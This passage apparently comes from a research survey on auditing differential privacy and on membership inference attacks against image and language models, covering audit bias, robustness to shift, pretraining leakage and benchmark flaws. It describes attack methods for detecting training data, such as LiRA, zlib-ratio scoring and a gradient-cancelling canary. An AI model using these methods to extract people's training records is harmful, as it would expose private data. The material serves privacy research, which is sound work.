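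When δ is 0, an attacker who starts with even odds can guess correctly about a canary with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If 95 of 100 guesses are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that this limit is at least 89.8%, and therefore that ε is at least 2.2.

Steinke and colleagues proved that the calculation is valid even though the canaries' scores aren't independent, because the coin flips were independent. However, the resulting bound is looser. A repeat of their CIFAR-10 audit with 5,000 canaries gave an audited ε of 3.57 for a model with a proven ε of 8, even though the auditor could observe the training. One-run audits are looser still when the auditor sees only the model's outputs.

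### Choosing the threshold after seeing the results

The repeat was part of a study by Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (October 2026), *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*. They found that many auditors calculate a bound at every possible attack threshold and report the highest. Each bound has only a small chance of being too high by luck, but picking the highest makes an overestimate more likely. One-run audits have the same problem if the auditor chooses the number of guesses afterwards.

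To measure the effect, Dorseuil and colleagues simulated audits of an algorithm whose true privacy they knew. At 95% confidence, at most 5% of the audits should have produced a bound that was too high. The proportion rose from 1.8% with 100 samples per group to 19.4% with 10,000. At that rate, a regulator using this method could wrongly accuse almost one compliant developer in five.

An auditor can avoid the bias by fixing the threshold in advance or by choosing it on one part of the data and calculating the bound on the rest. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest a default version of the second method that splits the data into five parts, chooses a threshold on each part in turn, and calculates a bound from the other four at a stricter confidence level. The table shows how valid methods changed the results of three earlier audits.

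| Audit | Proven ε | Uncorrected bound | Best valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many runs, auditor observes training | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Many runs, auditor observes training | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| One run, auditor observes training | 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| One run, auditor observes training | 8 | 3.57 | 3.1 |
| Many runs, auditor sees only the final model | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Many runs, auditor sees only the final model | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |

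The reductions overstate the bias somewhat, because the valid methods are too conservative. In the simulations, these methods' bounds were too high less than 0.5% of the time, when 5% would have been acceptable. Even so, the evidence that DP-SGD leaks almost as much as its proofs allow is now much weaker for small ε, though it remains strong for large ε.

### The gap between proved and audited privacy

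An audited ε well below the proven one could mean that the proof overestimates the privacy loss, or that nobody has found the right attack. In August 2026, Modi and colleagues proposed making the audited ε a target alongside the proven ε and accuracy. They designed a filter that lowers the audited ε without weakening the proven guarantee.

The filter scores each record during DP-SGD training, for example by the size of its gradient, and permanently drops the highest-scoring records in each class. Dropping five records per class in each of 100 passes removes 10% of CIFAR-10. A record's score depends on the other records only through the model, which is already differentially private. Two datasets that differ in one record therefore still differ in at most one after filtering, though it may be a different record, so the original proof still applies.

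Modi and colleagues tested the filter on models with a proven ε of 10, training 200 with a canary and 200 without. On handwritten digits, the most detectable canary gave an audited ε of 3.46 without the filter and 0 with it. When the canary was a mislabelled digit, the filter lowered the audited ε from 2.45 to 0.69, and when it was a mislabelled CIFAR-10 photo, from 0.47 to 0. With the filter, test accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points in 24 of 25 combinations of dataset, network and ε, and from 87.7% to 83.1% in the other.

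The thresholds in these audits were chosen after the results were known, and the audits relied on the Gaussian assumption. Both choices tend to raise the audited ε, which makes the filtered models look less private. They also raise ε for unfiltered models, and the difference between filtered and unfiltered models is smaller without these choices.

A more serious concern is that the filter removes unusual records and canaries are unusual by design, so it may have removed the auditors' test cases without protecting the subtler records that remain. To check, Modi and colleagues tried to design a canary that would escape the filter, but the filter always caught it before training ended. They also found that ordinary records were less exposed with the filter than canaries are without it.

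Modi and colleagues defeated the filter by giving the attacker direct control over gradients. The attacker planted 500 canaries with large gradients and 600 with slightly smaller ones in the opposite direction, so the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed only the first group, which exposed the second. The audited ε for the whole group rose from 4.43 to 27.26, the value this audit gives when an attack makes no mistakes. They couldn't reproduce the attack with real inputs, so it may not be a practical threat, but it shows that a filter can increase leakage.

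The filter may also remove rare but valid examples, which Feldman's theory suggests a model needs. Modi and colleagues report only a mild effect on minority groups when those groups are large enough or the filter removes few records. For now, a developer can honestly claim only the proven ε of 10. The audited value is low because current attacks fail, and a better attack could raise it.

### Auditing a finished model with unsuitable non-members

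Outside auditors often have only a finished model, some known members, and non-members from a different source. They can reweight the non-members, as in the test on White House titles. But when the members and non-members differ greatly, the resulting bound can fall to almost zero, even for a model that leaks.

Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*, predict the missing scores instead. They fit a model on only the available non-members to predict the attack's score from a record's features. They apply it to known members to estimate what those records would have scored if the target model had never trained on them. Comparing these estimates with the members' actual scores gives a bound on μ.

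The predictions are less reliable for records unlike any of the available non-members. To correct for this, Yang and colleagues sort the non-members by how closely they resemble the members. They fit the score model on the least similar group, test it on the most similar one, and record how much the error inflates the audit result. They repeat this with groups at different distances to see how the inflation grows, then subtract the amount expected for the real members.

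On CIFAR-10, an audit with suitable non-members gave a μ of 0.76, which corresponds to an attack that finds about 6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. With strongly brightened photos as the non-members, the uncorrected μ rose to 1.51 (about 21% of members) and the corrected μ was 0.42 (about 3%). The correction worked better on a language model fine-tuned on scientific papers from February 2023, with papers from February 2026 as non-members. The two versions of the correction gave 1.37 and 1.39, close to the 1.49 from an audit with suitable non-members.

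The method assumes that records with the same features would get similar scores whichever source they came from, and that errors on the available non-members are a fair guide to errors on the members. An outside auditor can't easily check either assumption. Yang and colleagues prove only that, under their assumptions, the corrected bound is unlikely to exceed the one from an audit with suitable non-members. They also recommend reporting the higher of the method's two results. Unless the auditor also tightens the confidence level, this introduces the kind of selection that Dorseuil and colleagues warn against.

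## Experiments that measure robustness to shift and privacy together

A model that relies on general rules instead of details of its training set should work better on new data and reveal less about individual records. Few studies have measured both properties in the same models. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020), on private prediction in health care, notes that private models should in theory generalize better out of distribution, but that nobody had tested this under dataset shift.

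### The case for causal features

Tople, Sharma and Nori (2020), in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*, compare two kinds of model. A causal model predicts an outcome only from its direct causes. An associational model may use any feature, including effects of the outcome and features that merely correlate with it. The distribution of the features can change between settings, but the relation between the causes and the outcome stays fixed. Their argument has three steps:

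1. The best causal model for the training distribution is also the best causal model for the new one. The best associational model may change, so its worst-case error on new records is at least as high.
2. With a large training set, replacing one record can move a causal model's weights no further than it can move an associational model's.
3. A smaller movement takes less noise to hide. If both models receive the same noise, the causal model has an equal or lower ε, and the best attacker has an equal or lower worst-case advantage.

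The theorem assumes that the developer has observed all the causal features, which is unrealistic for most problems. The second step also requires a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum, but the losses used to train deep networks aren't strongly convex in the network's weights.

A further difficulty is that Tople and colleagues let the non-members come from a different distribution than the members. For the loss-based attack that Yeom and colleagues analysed, the advantage then becomes

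(average loss on the new distribution − average training loss) / B,

where B is the largest possible loss. Tople and colleagues prove that, with unlimited training data, the advantage falls to zero for a causal model but generally not for an associational one. But with unlimited data, no single record affects either model. The remaining advantage comes from telling the two distributions apart, so it isn't evidence that the model remembers anyone.

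Their experiments fit this reading. On simulated medical data with known causes, when the non-members came from an altered distribution, attacks on a neural network that used every feature reached 80% accuracy, while attacks on the causal model stayed below 60%. When the non-members came from the original distribution, attacks on both models were close to guessing once the dataset had more than about 10,000 records.

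They also tested Colored MNIST, with IRM as the causal method. The attack was 53% accurate against IRM and 66% against ordinary training. The ordinarily trained model got 87% of the training images right but 16% of the test images, whose colours mostly followed the opposite rule. An attacker who knew the labels and answered "member" whenever this model was right would be correct 85.5% of the time, simply because the model fails on the new colours.

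Small mistakes in identifying the causes made the model only somewhat more vulnerable to the attack. In another simulation, the attack was 50% accurate against a model that used the two true causes, 52% after the researchers added one wrong feature, and 61% after they added two. It was 76% accurate against a neural network that used all the features.

### Testing domain-generalization methods

Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models*, dropped the assumption that developers know the causal features. They compared ordinary training and IRM with five other methods:

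- CSD separates the last layer's weights into a part common to all domains and a domain-specific part, and predicts with the common part.
- Random-Match trains the network to represent images of the same class from different domains alike.
- MatchDG does the same for pairs of images that it infers have the same stable features.
- Perfect-Match uses the true pairs, such as one handwritten digit at two angles.
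- Hybrid combines MatchDG with pairs made by altering an image, for data where nobody knows the true pairs.

The first two datasets contained handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The networks trained on images rotated by 15 to 75 degrees, and the test images were upright or rotated by 90 degrees. To measure stable features, the researchers ranked images by how closely their representations in the network matched that of a given image, then noted the rank of the same object at another angle. A low average rank means the network represents the object more than its angle. The attack labelled an image as a member if its loss was below the average loss of known members.

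Methods that were more accurate at the new angles usually resisted the attack better, and Perfect-Match did best on both. But Random-Match was more accurate than IRM at the new angles and easier to attack. The measure of stable features predicted how the methods ranked against the attack on both datasets, whether the networks had trained on two, three or five angles.

A more accurate network can leak more about its training data, because accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, while the attack uses the loss. Suppose every training image has a loss of 0.01. Network A misclassifies 30% of new images and gives the rest a loss of 0.01, so a loss threshold tells training images from new ones with 65% accuracy. Network B classifies every new image correctly but with a loss of 0.1, so a loss threshold tells them apart every time.

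The third dataset had chest X-rays from three sources, with pneumonia as the label. Mahajan and colleagues added a spurious feature by shifting all the training images without pneumonia downwards. When either of two sources was the test domain, methods with a smaller generalization gap were harder to attack. With the third source as the test domain, CSD had a larger gap than MatchDG but was about equally easy to attack. The researchers had no way to measure stable features in X-rays, so they could not test the main finding on this dataset.

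In all these tests, the members came from the training domains and the non-members from the test domains. A network that ignores rotation will give similar losses at every angle, regardless of what it has memorized. The attack's success could therefore depend on how stable a network's features are, even if no network had memorized anything. In the audits by Yang and colleagues, using non-members from a related photo collection gave a lower bound on μ of 2.00 without their correction and 0.59 with it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, those values correspond to finding about 37% and 4% of members. Mahajan and colleagues also propose using the attack to measure stable features when choosing between models, and this problem does not undermine that use. Testing the privacy claim requires using unseen images at the training angles as non-members.

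Two of their other results don't depend on comparing members with non-members. At the same ε, Perfect-Match was consistently more accurate at new angles than ordinary training. In a separate experiment, they coloured 70% of the digits at random, and an attacker tried to tell from a network's output whether a submitted digit was coloured. The attacker was right 97.7% of the time with ordinary training and 69.9% with Perfect-Match, although both networks were about 95% accurate at the new angles. An attacker who always answered "coloured" would be right about 70% of the time, so Perfect-Match's output may have revealed nothing about colour.

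### Small groups

Private training tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, cut the number of 8s in a set of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500. A network trained without DP-SGD was 97% accurate on 8s and 99% on 2s. With DP-SGD at an ε of about 6.2, accuracy fell to 77% on 8s but only to 98% on 2s.

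A batch of 256 images had only two or three 8s. Early in training, their average gradient had a length of about 12, compared with less than 3 for common digits. Clipping every gradient to a length of 1 therefore shrank the gradients of 8s much more, and the noise could more easily obscure what remained. With clipping but no noise, accuracy on 8s was 93%, so most of the drop in accuracy appeared only when noise was added too.

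Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and rarer kinds of animal. The private model did well on reptiles despite being trained on few pictures of them, so group size wasn't the only factor. If a group that the model handles badly becomes more common after deployment, average accuracy falls.

Small groups can also be easier to attack. In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) ran LiRA separately on each group in five datasets with spurious features. Members and non-members came from random halves of the same data, so a difference between domains can't explain the results. The table shows the share of members the attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For Waterbirds, the false-positive rate is about 3% because the smallest groups have too few images for a lower rate.

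| Dataset | Majority group, ordinary training | Minority group, ordinary training | Minority group, group DRO | Minority group, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.1% | 30.9% | 31.1% | 33.2% |
| CelebA | 0.27% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 5.9% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| CivilComments | 0.10% | 0.44% | 0.43% | 0.32% |
| FMoW | 7.5% | 6.3% | not tested | 6.4% |

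On Waterbirds, the attack did no better than guessing for the majority group but identified almost a third of the minority group. Group DRO and retraining the last layer made the networks more accurate on their worst groups, but neither consistently reduced leakage. Zhang and colleagues found that the networks still memorized the minority records about as much as before, or slightly more with group DRO. All their reference models used ordinary training, so the attack may understate leakage from group DRO and last-layer retraining.

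FMoW was the exception, perhaps because it has 62 classes. When the researchers merged these into four, the attack found fewer members in most groups and on average, but it still found about 6% of the minority group, so the gap between groups widened.

Feldman's account of memorization helps explain why both ordinary and private training can harm small groups. Ordinary training memorizes their rare records, which exposes those records to privacy attacks. Private training limits this memorization, which makes the model less accurate on these groups. On CelebA, a smaller ε could protect the worst group better but would reduce accuracy.

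Privacy might still help group DRO, which fails when a network fits every training record perfectly. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) points out that differential privacy implies a stronger property than standard generalization. With differential privacy, a low training loss on the worst group is therefore better evidence that the loss will be low on new members of that group.

### Fine-tuned models can leak their pretraining data

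Pretraining reduces the accuracy lost to private training, but it adds a second set of records to protect. Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, tested whether an attacker who can query only the fine-tuned model can identify pretraining records.

The attack uses the model's scores for all the new task's classes, because the record's original class may not exist in that task. For example, pretraining on a particular photo of a dugong, a marine mammal, made fine-tuned models more confident that the photo showed an elephant or a platypus. The attacker pretrains and fine-tunes 128 reference models, including the record in the pretraining data for about half of them, then trains a classifier to recognise the record's effect on the scores.

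For networks pretrained on CIFAR-100, the attack found 5.7% of pretraining members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when the new task was to sort similar photos into broader categories. It found 2.0% when the new task was CIFAR-10 and 0.5% when it was recognising pet breeds. LiRA found 15.6% when it queried the original network directly. The pet task also required retraining the whole network, so its low figure isn't due only to its dissimilarity from the pretraining task. On CIFAR-10, retraining 90% of the weights instead of only the last layer reduced the share of members found from 2.0% to 1.1%.

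A simple Gaussian model separates the two influences. A developer wants to estimate the mean of a new distribution from m new records and a much larger number, n, of old ones. Each record has d independent coordinates with variance 1, and the two means are a distance s apart. The developer publishes α times the old average plus (1 − α) times the new one. Using more old data reduces noise but adds bias, and the expected squared error is lowest when

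α = (d/m) / (s² + d/n + d/m).

The attacker's score measures whether the published average deviates from its expected value in the same direction as the suspected record deviates from the old mean. The score averages αd/n for members and zero for non-members. In an example with 12,000 coordinates, a distance of 5 gives a best α of 0.77 and an attack AUC of 0.96, while a distance of 10 gives 0.51 and 0.78. A larger shift weakens the leak only because the developer relies less on the old data, so the distance would make no difference if α were fixed.

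Private fine-tuning doesn't prevent this leak. With an ε of 0.5, the attack still identified 3.3% of pretraining members in the broader-categories test. Abascal and colleagues also attacked about 1,000 records that were used in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and identified 2.5% of them. The privacy guarantee covers only fine-tuning. If it covered both stages, it would limit an attack to about 0.16% of members.

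### Private training on medical images

The evidence on private models at unfamiliar hospitals is encouraging but limited. *Preserving privacy in domain transfer of medical AI models* (2023) reports that differentially private training with ε of about 1 had almost no effect on the accuracy or demographic fairness of chest X-ray models at outside institutions.

A later study suggests that such results depend heavily on pretraining. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, fine-tuned the same network from five starting points on each of five X-ray datasets. The table gives the average AUC for diagnosis on unseen X-rays from the same datasets.

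| Starting point | Without privacy | ε of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 63.9% | 52.1% |
| Labelled everyday photos | 84.6% | 66.8% |
| Unlabelled everyday photos | 85.7% | 73.2% |
| Chest X-rays, private pretraining | 84.4% | 77.2% |
| Chest X-rays, ordinary pretraining | 87.1% | 82.1% |

Pretraining on X-rays from a separate dataset beat pretraining on labelled photos by only 2.6 points when the later training was not private, but by 15.3 points when it was. This is probably because the noise added for privacy does less harm when the model has less left to learn. When the later training was private, non-private pretraining on X-rays also gave the best results for the worst-performing demographic group, but it leaves the pretraining patients unprotected. Protecting them too lowered the score by about 5 points at the strictest privacy setting, and the model still did better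 than those pretrained on everyday photos.

### Privacy for the inputs a model adapts to

Test-time adaptation creates another risk because it makes the model's weights depend on the images users submit. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) added clipping and noise to five adaptation methods in *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy*. Each image contributes to only one update, so its privacy loss doesn't build up over time.

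On the most severe version of ImageNet-C, the unadapted model was 55.0% accurate and ordinary Tent reached 60.8%. Private Tent reached 62.1% at an ε of 10 and was only 2.3 points below ordinary Tent at an ε of 1. Tent with clipping but no noise was the most accurate, at 64.9%. The other four methods lost 1.2 to 2.9 points with private updates, even at an ε of 20, although clipping alone improved all of them slightly.

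Clipping can help during test-time adaptation even though it can harm small groups in ordinary training, because large gradients have different sources in the two settings. A rare training record usually has a correct label, so the model loses useful information when clipping shrinks that record's gradient. At test time there are no labels, and a large gradient may come from a wrong guess that would dominate the update without clipping.

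### Where the goals conflict

Robustness and privacy conflict most clearly for rare but valid records. Pretraining on related data eases this conflict by giving the model another way to learn about such records, but the pretraining data may then need protection too. The group-robustness methods tested with LiRA raised accuracy on the worst group while hardly changing leakage. Clipping during test-time adaptation is the best evidence that one technique can serve both goals, though it protects users' inputs and not the training data. It remains unclear whether stable features reduce memorization in real networks, because the main experiments compared members and non-members from different domains.

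## Membership inference on language models

Researchers can rarely afford to retrain a large language model with and without a chosen record. They usually attack a model that has already been trained and take non-members from other sources, so differences between the member and non-member text have distorted much of the evidence on how well these attacks work.

### Why language models are a hard case

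Most language models predict each token from the text before it. The loss on a passage is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token. In pre-training, the long first stage of training, developers usually go through their data only about once. The image classifiers in the LiRA experiments were trained on each photo many times, so they had more opportunity to memorize it.

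In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested membership inference attacks on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The attacks generally worked better after the first few thousand training steps, then became less effective as the models saw more text. On another set of models, trained repeatedly on the same data, success rose roughly in line with the number of passes.

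Membership is also less clearly defined for language models. A news article that was never in the training set may quote a speech that appears in ten articles that were. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in non-member Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data, compared with 41.0% for medical papers and 76.9% for computer code. Conversely, when they changed a few words in a training document, the attacks often classified it as a non-member with higher confidence than real non-members. This classification is correct by the usual definition, but it wouldn't reassure someone whose medical notes were in the training set with slightly different wording.

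Attackers who can't train their own reference models could use other developers' models, but these are poor substitutes because they have usually been trained on much of the same web text. If a reference model was trained on the suspected record, comparing the target model with it reveals little about whether the target was too.

### Scores that need no retraining

Most attacks on pre-trained models therefore use cheap scores. The simplest is the loss, but it is low for any predictable text, such as a software licence, whether or not the model trained on it. Three other scores try to correct for this:

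- **Loss relative to compressed length.** The attacker divides the loss by the size of the passage after compression with zlib, a standard program. Suppose two passages are equally long. A repetitive one has a loss of 1.5 and compresses to 150 bytes, and a varied one has a loss of 2 and compresses to 400 bytes. The repetitive passage has the lower loss, but the varied one has the lower ratio (0.005 against 0.010) and so looks more like a member.
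- **The least likely tokens.** Min-k% averages −log p over only the k% of tokens that the model found least likely. With k at 20, a passage of 200 tokens gets its score from the 40 most surprising ones. The idea is that unseen text will usually contain a few words the model finds very unlikely, while training has made such words less surprising in members.
- **Neighbouring texts.** The attacker alters a few words to make similar passages and checks whether the original has an unusually low loss compared with them.

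Duan and colleagues tested these scores, along with one that subtracts the loss of a public reference model. For the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion weights, the AUCs on the Pile as a whole were between 0.51 and 0.56. The main exception was computer code, where they reached 0.69.

### How the benchmarks went wrong

Other studies had reported AUCs of around 0.8 for similar attacks. Many used WikiMIA, a benchmark whose members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and whose non-members are pages from 2023 or later. The benchmark is convenient because any model trained between those dates could have seen only the first group, but the two groups also cover different events.

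Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate members from non-members without a language model. They first guessed "member" if the latest date in a passage was before 2023. This found 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, while the best published attack had found 43.2%. A bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a passage and ignores their order, found 94.7%.

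They found the same problem in seven other benchmarks, including some whose designers had tried to avoid it. In one, the members and non-members were all books published between 1850 and 1910 from Project Gutenberg, an online library. But the library had added the non-members later, after making small changes to the text it puts at the front of each book, such as ending some web links in ".html" instead of ".htm". A blind baseline using such details found 55.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 18.8% for the best attack. Another benchmark compared research papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. Even one month made a difference, since "GPT-4" and a label used in submissions to a conference with a March deadline were about 25 times more common in the later papers. But the blind baseline only narrowly beat the best attack there, by 2.7% to 2.5%.

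Das and colleagues describe the published attacks as "worse than chance". This is somewhat unfair, because most of the blind classifiers were trained on labelled members and non-members from the benchmark itself, and the attacks usually had no such data. An attack that loses to a blind baseline may still detect some memorization, but the benchmark can't show whether it does.

### Deduplicating one side

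Das and colleagues recommend testing models whose developers set aside a random part of the data before training. The Pile has such a test set, but deduplication can bias even a random split. One version of Pythia was trained on a deduplicated copy of the training data, while duplicates remained in the test set. Duan and colleagues' benchmark, MIMIR, instead removed test documents that overlapped too much with the training data.

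Wang and colleagues explain why the second approach also fails. Suppose a rare document occurs twice in the original collection. If both copies fall in the training set, deduplication leaves one, but if both fall in the test set, both stay because a comparison with the training set finds no match. A strict filter has a larger effect, because it removes non-members that contain common quotations and standard phrases but leaves similar documents among the members. The remaining non-members are unusually original, and a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some versions of the benchmark. The sound method is to deduplicate the whole collection before splitting it at random, but only the developer can do this, and only before training.

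### Two repaired benchmarks

CheckMIABench, which Wang and colleagues released in June 2026, does not need a separate test set. Developers shuffle their data before training, so the text a model is trained on before any given step comes from the same distribution as the text it is trained on afterwards. Wang and colleagues took a saved copy of each Pythia model from step 97,000, shortly before the end of its first pass through the data. They used text from before that step as members and text from after it as non-members.

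On this split, blind baselines had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.51, as expected. All six attacks scored in the same range on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The standard errors were about 0.013, so the test could have missed a true AUC of 0.52 but not one of 0.60. The method works only for models whose developers publish the training data, its order and intermediate copies of the model.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues reported higher figures in *OLMO-DETECT* (October 2026) for OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Their benchmark also covers mid-training, a later stage that uses selected high-quality data, and post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions. They took non-members from the same sources as the training data and rejected any document in which 20% or more of the 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. They then chose members with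 similar word frequencies, lengths and, where known, dates. Bag-of-words classifiers had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.52.

The best of 15 attacks that need no labelled examples was the zlib ratio, one of the oldest, with an average AUC of 0.68. It averaged 0.59 on pre-training data and 0.78 on mid-training data. The kind of text mattered more than the training stage, as the table shows for some of the data. The AUCs in the table are averages over the eight or so attacks that did best overall.

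| Data | Stage | AUC | Average copies of each member in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | Pre-training | 0.62 | 9.0 |
| Research papers | Pre-training | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Web pages on mathematics | Pre-training | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| Programming questions and answers | Mid-training | 0.61 | 6.0 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | Mid-training | 0.88 | 6.0 |
| GSM8K problems with worked reasoning | Post-training | 0.90 | 1.3 |
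| Harder mathematics problems with worked reasoning | Post-training | 0.74 | 1.5 |

Shi and colleagues don't establish why sets of mathematics problems are so easy to detect. They rule out the number of copies as the explanation, because the web pages had the most copies and much lower AUCs, but their count may miss reworded versions of the same problem.

They also made a version of the benchmark with randomly chosen members, which no longer matched the non-members. This changed the attacks' AUCs by as much as 0.42, raising some and lowering others. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC of the simple loss attack by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib ratio by 0.31. A shift between members and non-members can therefore hide a real leak or create the appearance of one.

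Several differences help explain why CheckMIABench found almost nothing while OLMo-Detect found a moderate leak. CheckMIABench covers only pre-training text, while much of OLMo-Detect's average comes from mathematics problems. The Pythia models were generally trained on each member once, but some of OLMo-Detect's members had many copies. OLMo-Detect also makes the task easier by removing non-members that resemble the training data. Finally, it includes larger models, and the zlib ratio's average AUC rose from 0.63 for the smallest OLMo 2 model to 0.72 for the largest.

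Some of the difference could also come from a remaining distribution shift, because OLMo-Detect applies its overlap filter only to non-members. The bag-of-words check is reassuring but not conclusive, because it ignores word order and some types of data had fewer than 200 members and 200 non-members. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

### Correcting for shift afterwards

For most commercial models, outsiders can't build either kind of benchmark. They can instead reweight the non-members with the method of Even and colleagues. It estimates memorization as the average of Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is a record's attack score if the model trained on it and Y(0) is its score if the model did not. Only Y(1) is observable for members, so the evaluator estimates their missing Y(0) from non-members:

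effect = (1/n₁) · [ Σ over members of Y − Σ over non-members of Y · π(x)/(1 − π(x)) ],

where n₁ is the number of members and π(x) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that record x is a member.

Suppose 80% of the members are sports articles and 20% are political, while an equal number of non-members are 20% sports and 80% political. The model has memorized nothing, but its loss is 2 on sports articles and 3 on political ones. The average loss is therefore 2.2 for members and 2.8 for non-members, which looks like a leak. The classifier gives sports articles an 80% chance of being members, so non-member sports articles get a weight of 4 and political ones a weight of 0.25. The weighted average for non-members is 0.2 × 4 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 3 = 2.2, the same as for members, so the apparent leak disappears.

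Even and colleagues tested the correction on an image classifier with deliberately mismatched members and non-members. The uncorrected AUC was about 0.72 and the corrected one 0.63, close to the 0.65 they measured with matched images. In a simulation with differentially private training, the uncorrected attack appeared to exceed the privacy guarantee's limit, which no real leak can do, but the corrected result stayed within it.

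The correction rests on three assumptions:

- **Overlap.** Every kind of member must have a reasonable chance of appearing among the non-members. If the classifier is 99% sure that a non-member is a member, that one record gets a weight of 99 and can dominate the estimate. On WikiMIA, where simple word counts separate the groups almost perfectly, the correction would have very little to work with.
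- **A good classifier.** The estimated probabilities must be close to the true ones and reflect every difference that affects the attack's score. This conflicts with the first assumption. A very detailed description of each text may leave no overlap at all, while a simple one, such as word counts, may miss differences in style that change the loss.
- **Stability.** As in a one-run evaluation, no single record may change the model's loss on the others by much. Networks that fit their training data almost perfectly come close to meeting this condition. A language model that sees its data once doesn't fit it that closely, although any one document among billions probably has little influence on the rest.

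A variant of the method also predicts each member's Y(0) directly from its text. With enough data, this variant gives the right answer if either the prediction or the classifier is correct, but it still needs overlap.

Even and colleagues applied the correction to the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on text where one-sided deduplication had created a shift between members and non-members. For research papers, medical papers and code, the correction removed most of the attack's apparent success. They take this as a sign of little memorization, which fits the CheckMIABench results. But members and non-members overlapped least in these sources, so the corrected figures are least reliable there.

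### Attacks with thousands of reference models

Near-random results from low-compute scores could mean that pre-trained models memorize little or that the attacks are weak. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA, which uses reference models to estimate how training on a record changes a model's output, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, each on a random half of a fixed set of web pages, so members and non-members came from the same distribution.

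Each attack used 128 reference models, since doubling the number to 256 barely helped. Each model trained on its data once, with about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of compute. AUCs didn't rise steadily with model size. They ranged from 0.55, for the model with a billion weights, to 0.70, for one with 85 million. Strong attacks can therefore detect text that a model has trained on only once, so the failure of scores that take little compute doesn't prove that nothing leaks.

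Repeating the training data made the attack more successful. On a model with 44 million weights, the attack had an AUC of 0.62 after one pass over the data, but 0.74 after two passes over half as much data. On a model with 140 million weights, it reached 0.80 after ten passes. When the amount of data was fixed, larger models leaked more.

These results are close to a best case for an attacker, who normally could not train 128 copies of the target on similar data. They may also be slightly too high, since Jälkö and colleagues found that drawing every training set from the same fixed collection exaggerates LiRA's success. Many current models train on far more text per weight than these did, which probably makes most documents harder to detect.

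An attack with an AUC of 0.7 also provides little evidence about any one document. Of the 1,000 passages that LiRA rated most likely to be members of the 140-million-weight model's training set, 713 were. Half of all candidates in this test were members. If only 1% had been, the same evidence would have given each of these passages about a 2.4% chance of being a member.

Individual decisions were also unstable. Hayes and colleagues repeated the attack on models that differed only in random details of training, such as data order. For many members, the attack was right about half the time. The final version of the study, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, describes many decisions as statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. Longer passages and those seen late in training were easier to detect.

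### Fine-tuned models leak far more

Fine-tuning usually makes several passes through a much smaller dataset than pretraining uses. Developers often start from a public model, which gives the attacker an excellent reference model because any difference between the two versions comes from the fine-tuning.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction for the next token is wrong. They measure how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token at each position, then divide the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases to get the score. These positions are more informative because a training step pushes the correct token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that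 token. The push is 0.05 when p is 0.95, but 0.9 when p is 0.1.

They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 10,000 passages from each of three sources, for three passes through the data. The attack's AUCs were between 0.95 and 0.99. The attack was much less successful when they used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The table shows the share of members the attack found at a 1% false-positive rate after fine-tuning on news articles.

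| Model | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion weights | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Some of LoRA's protection may come from the model learning less from the new text. The protection also weakened as the models grew, and Ilić and colleagues tested only one LoRA configuration.

Jun and No (2026), in *JUMP*, attacked fine-tuned diffusion language models. These models fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage instead of writing from left to right, so an attacker can choose which tokens to hide. JUMP simultaneously hides the 64 tokens that the original model is likely to predict worst, then measures how much better the fine-tuned model predicts them than the original does. It caps each token's contribution so that a few extreme values can't dominate the result.

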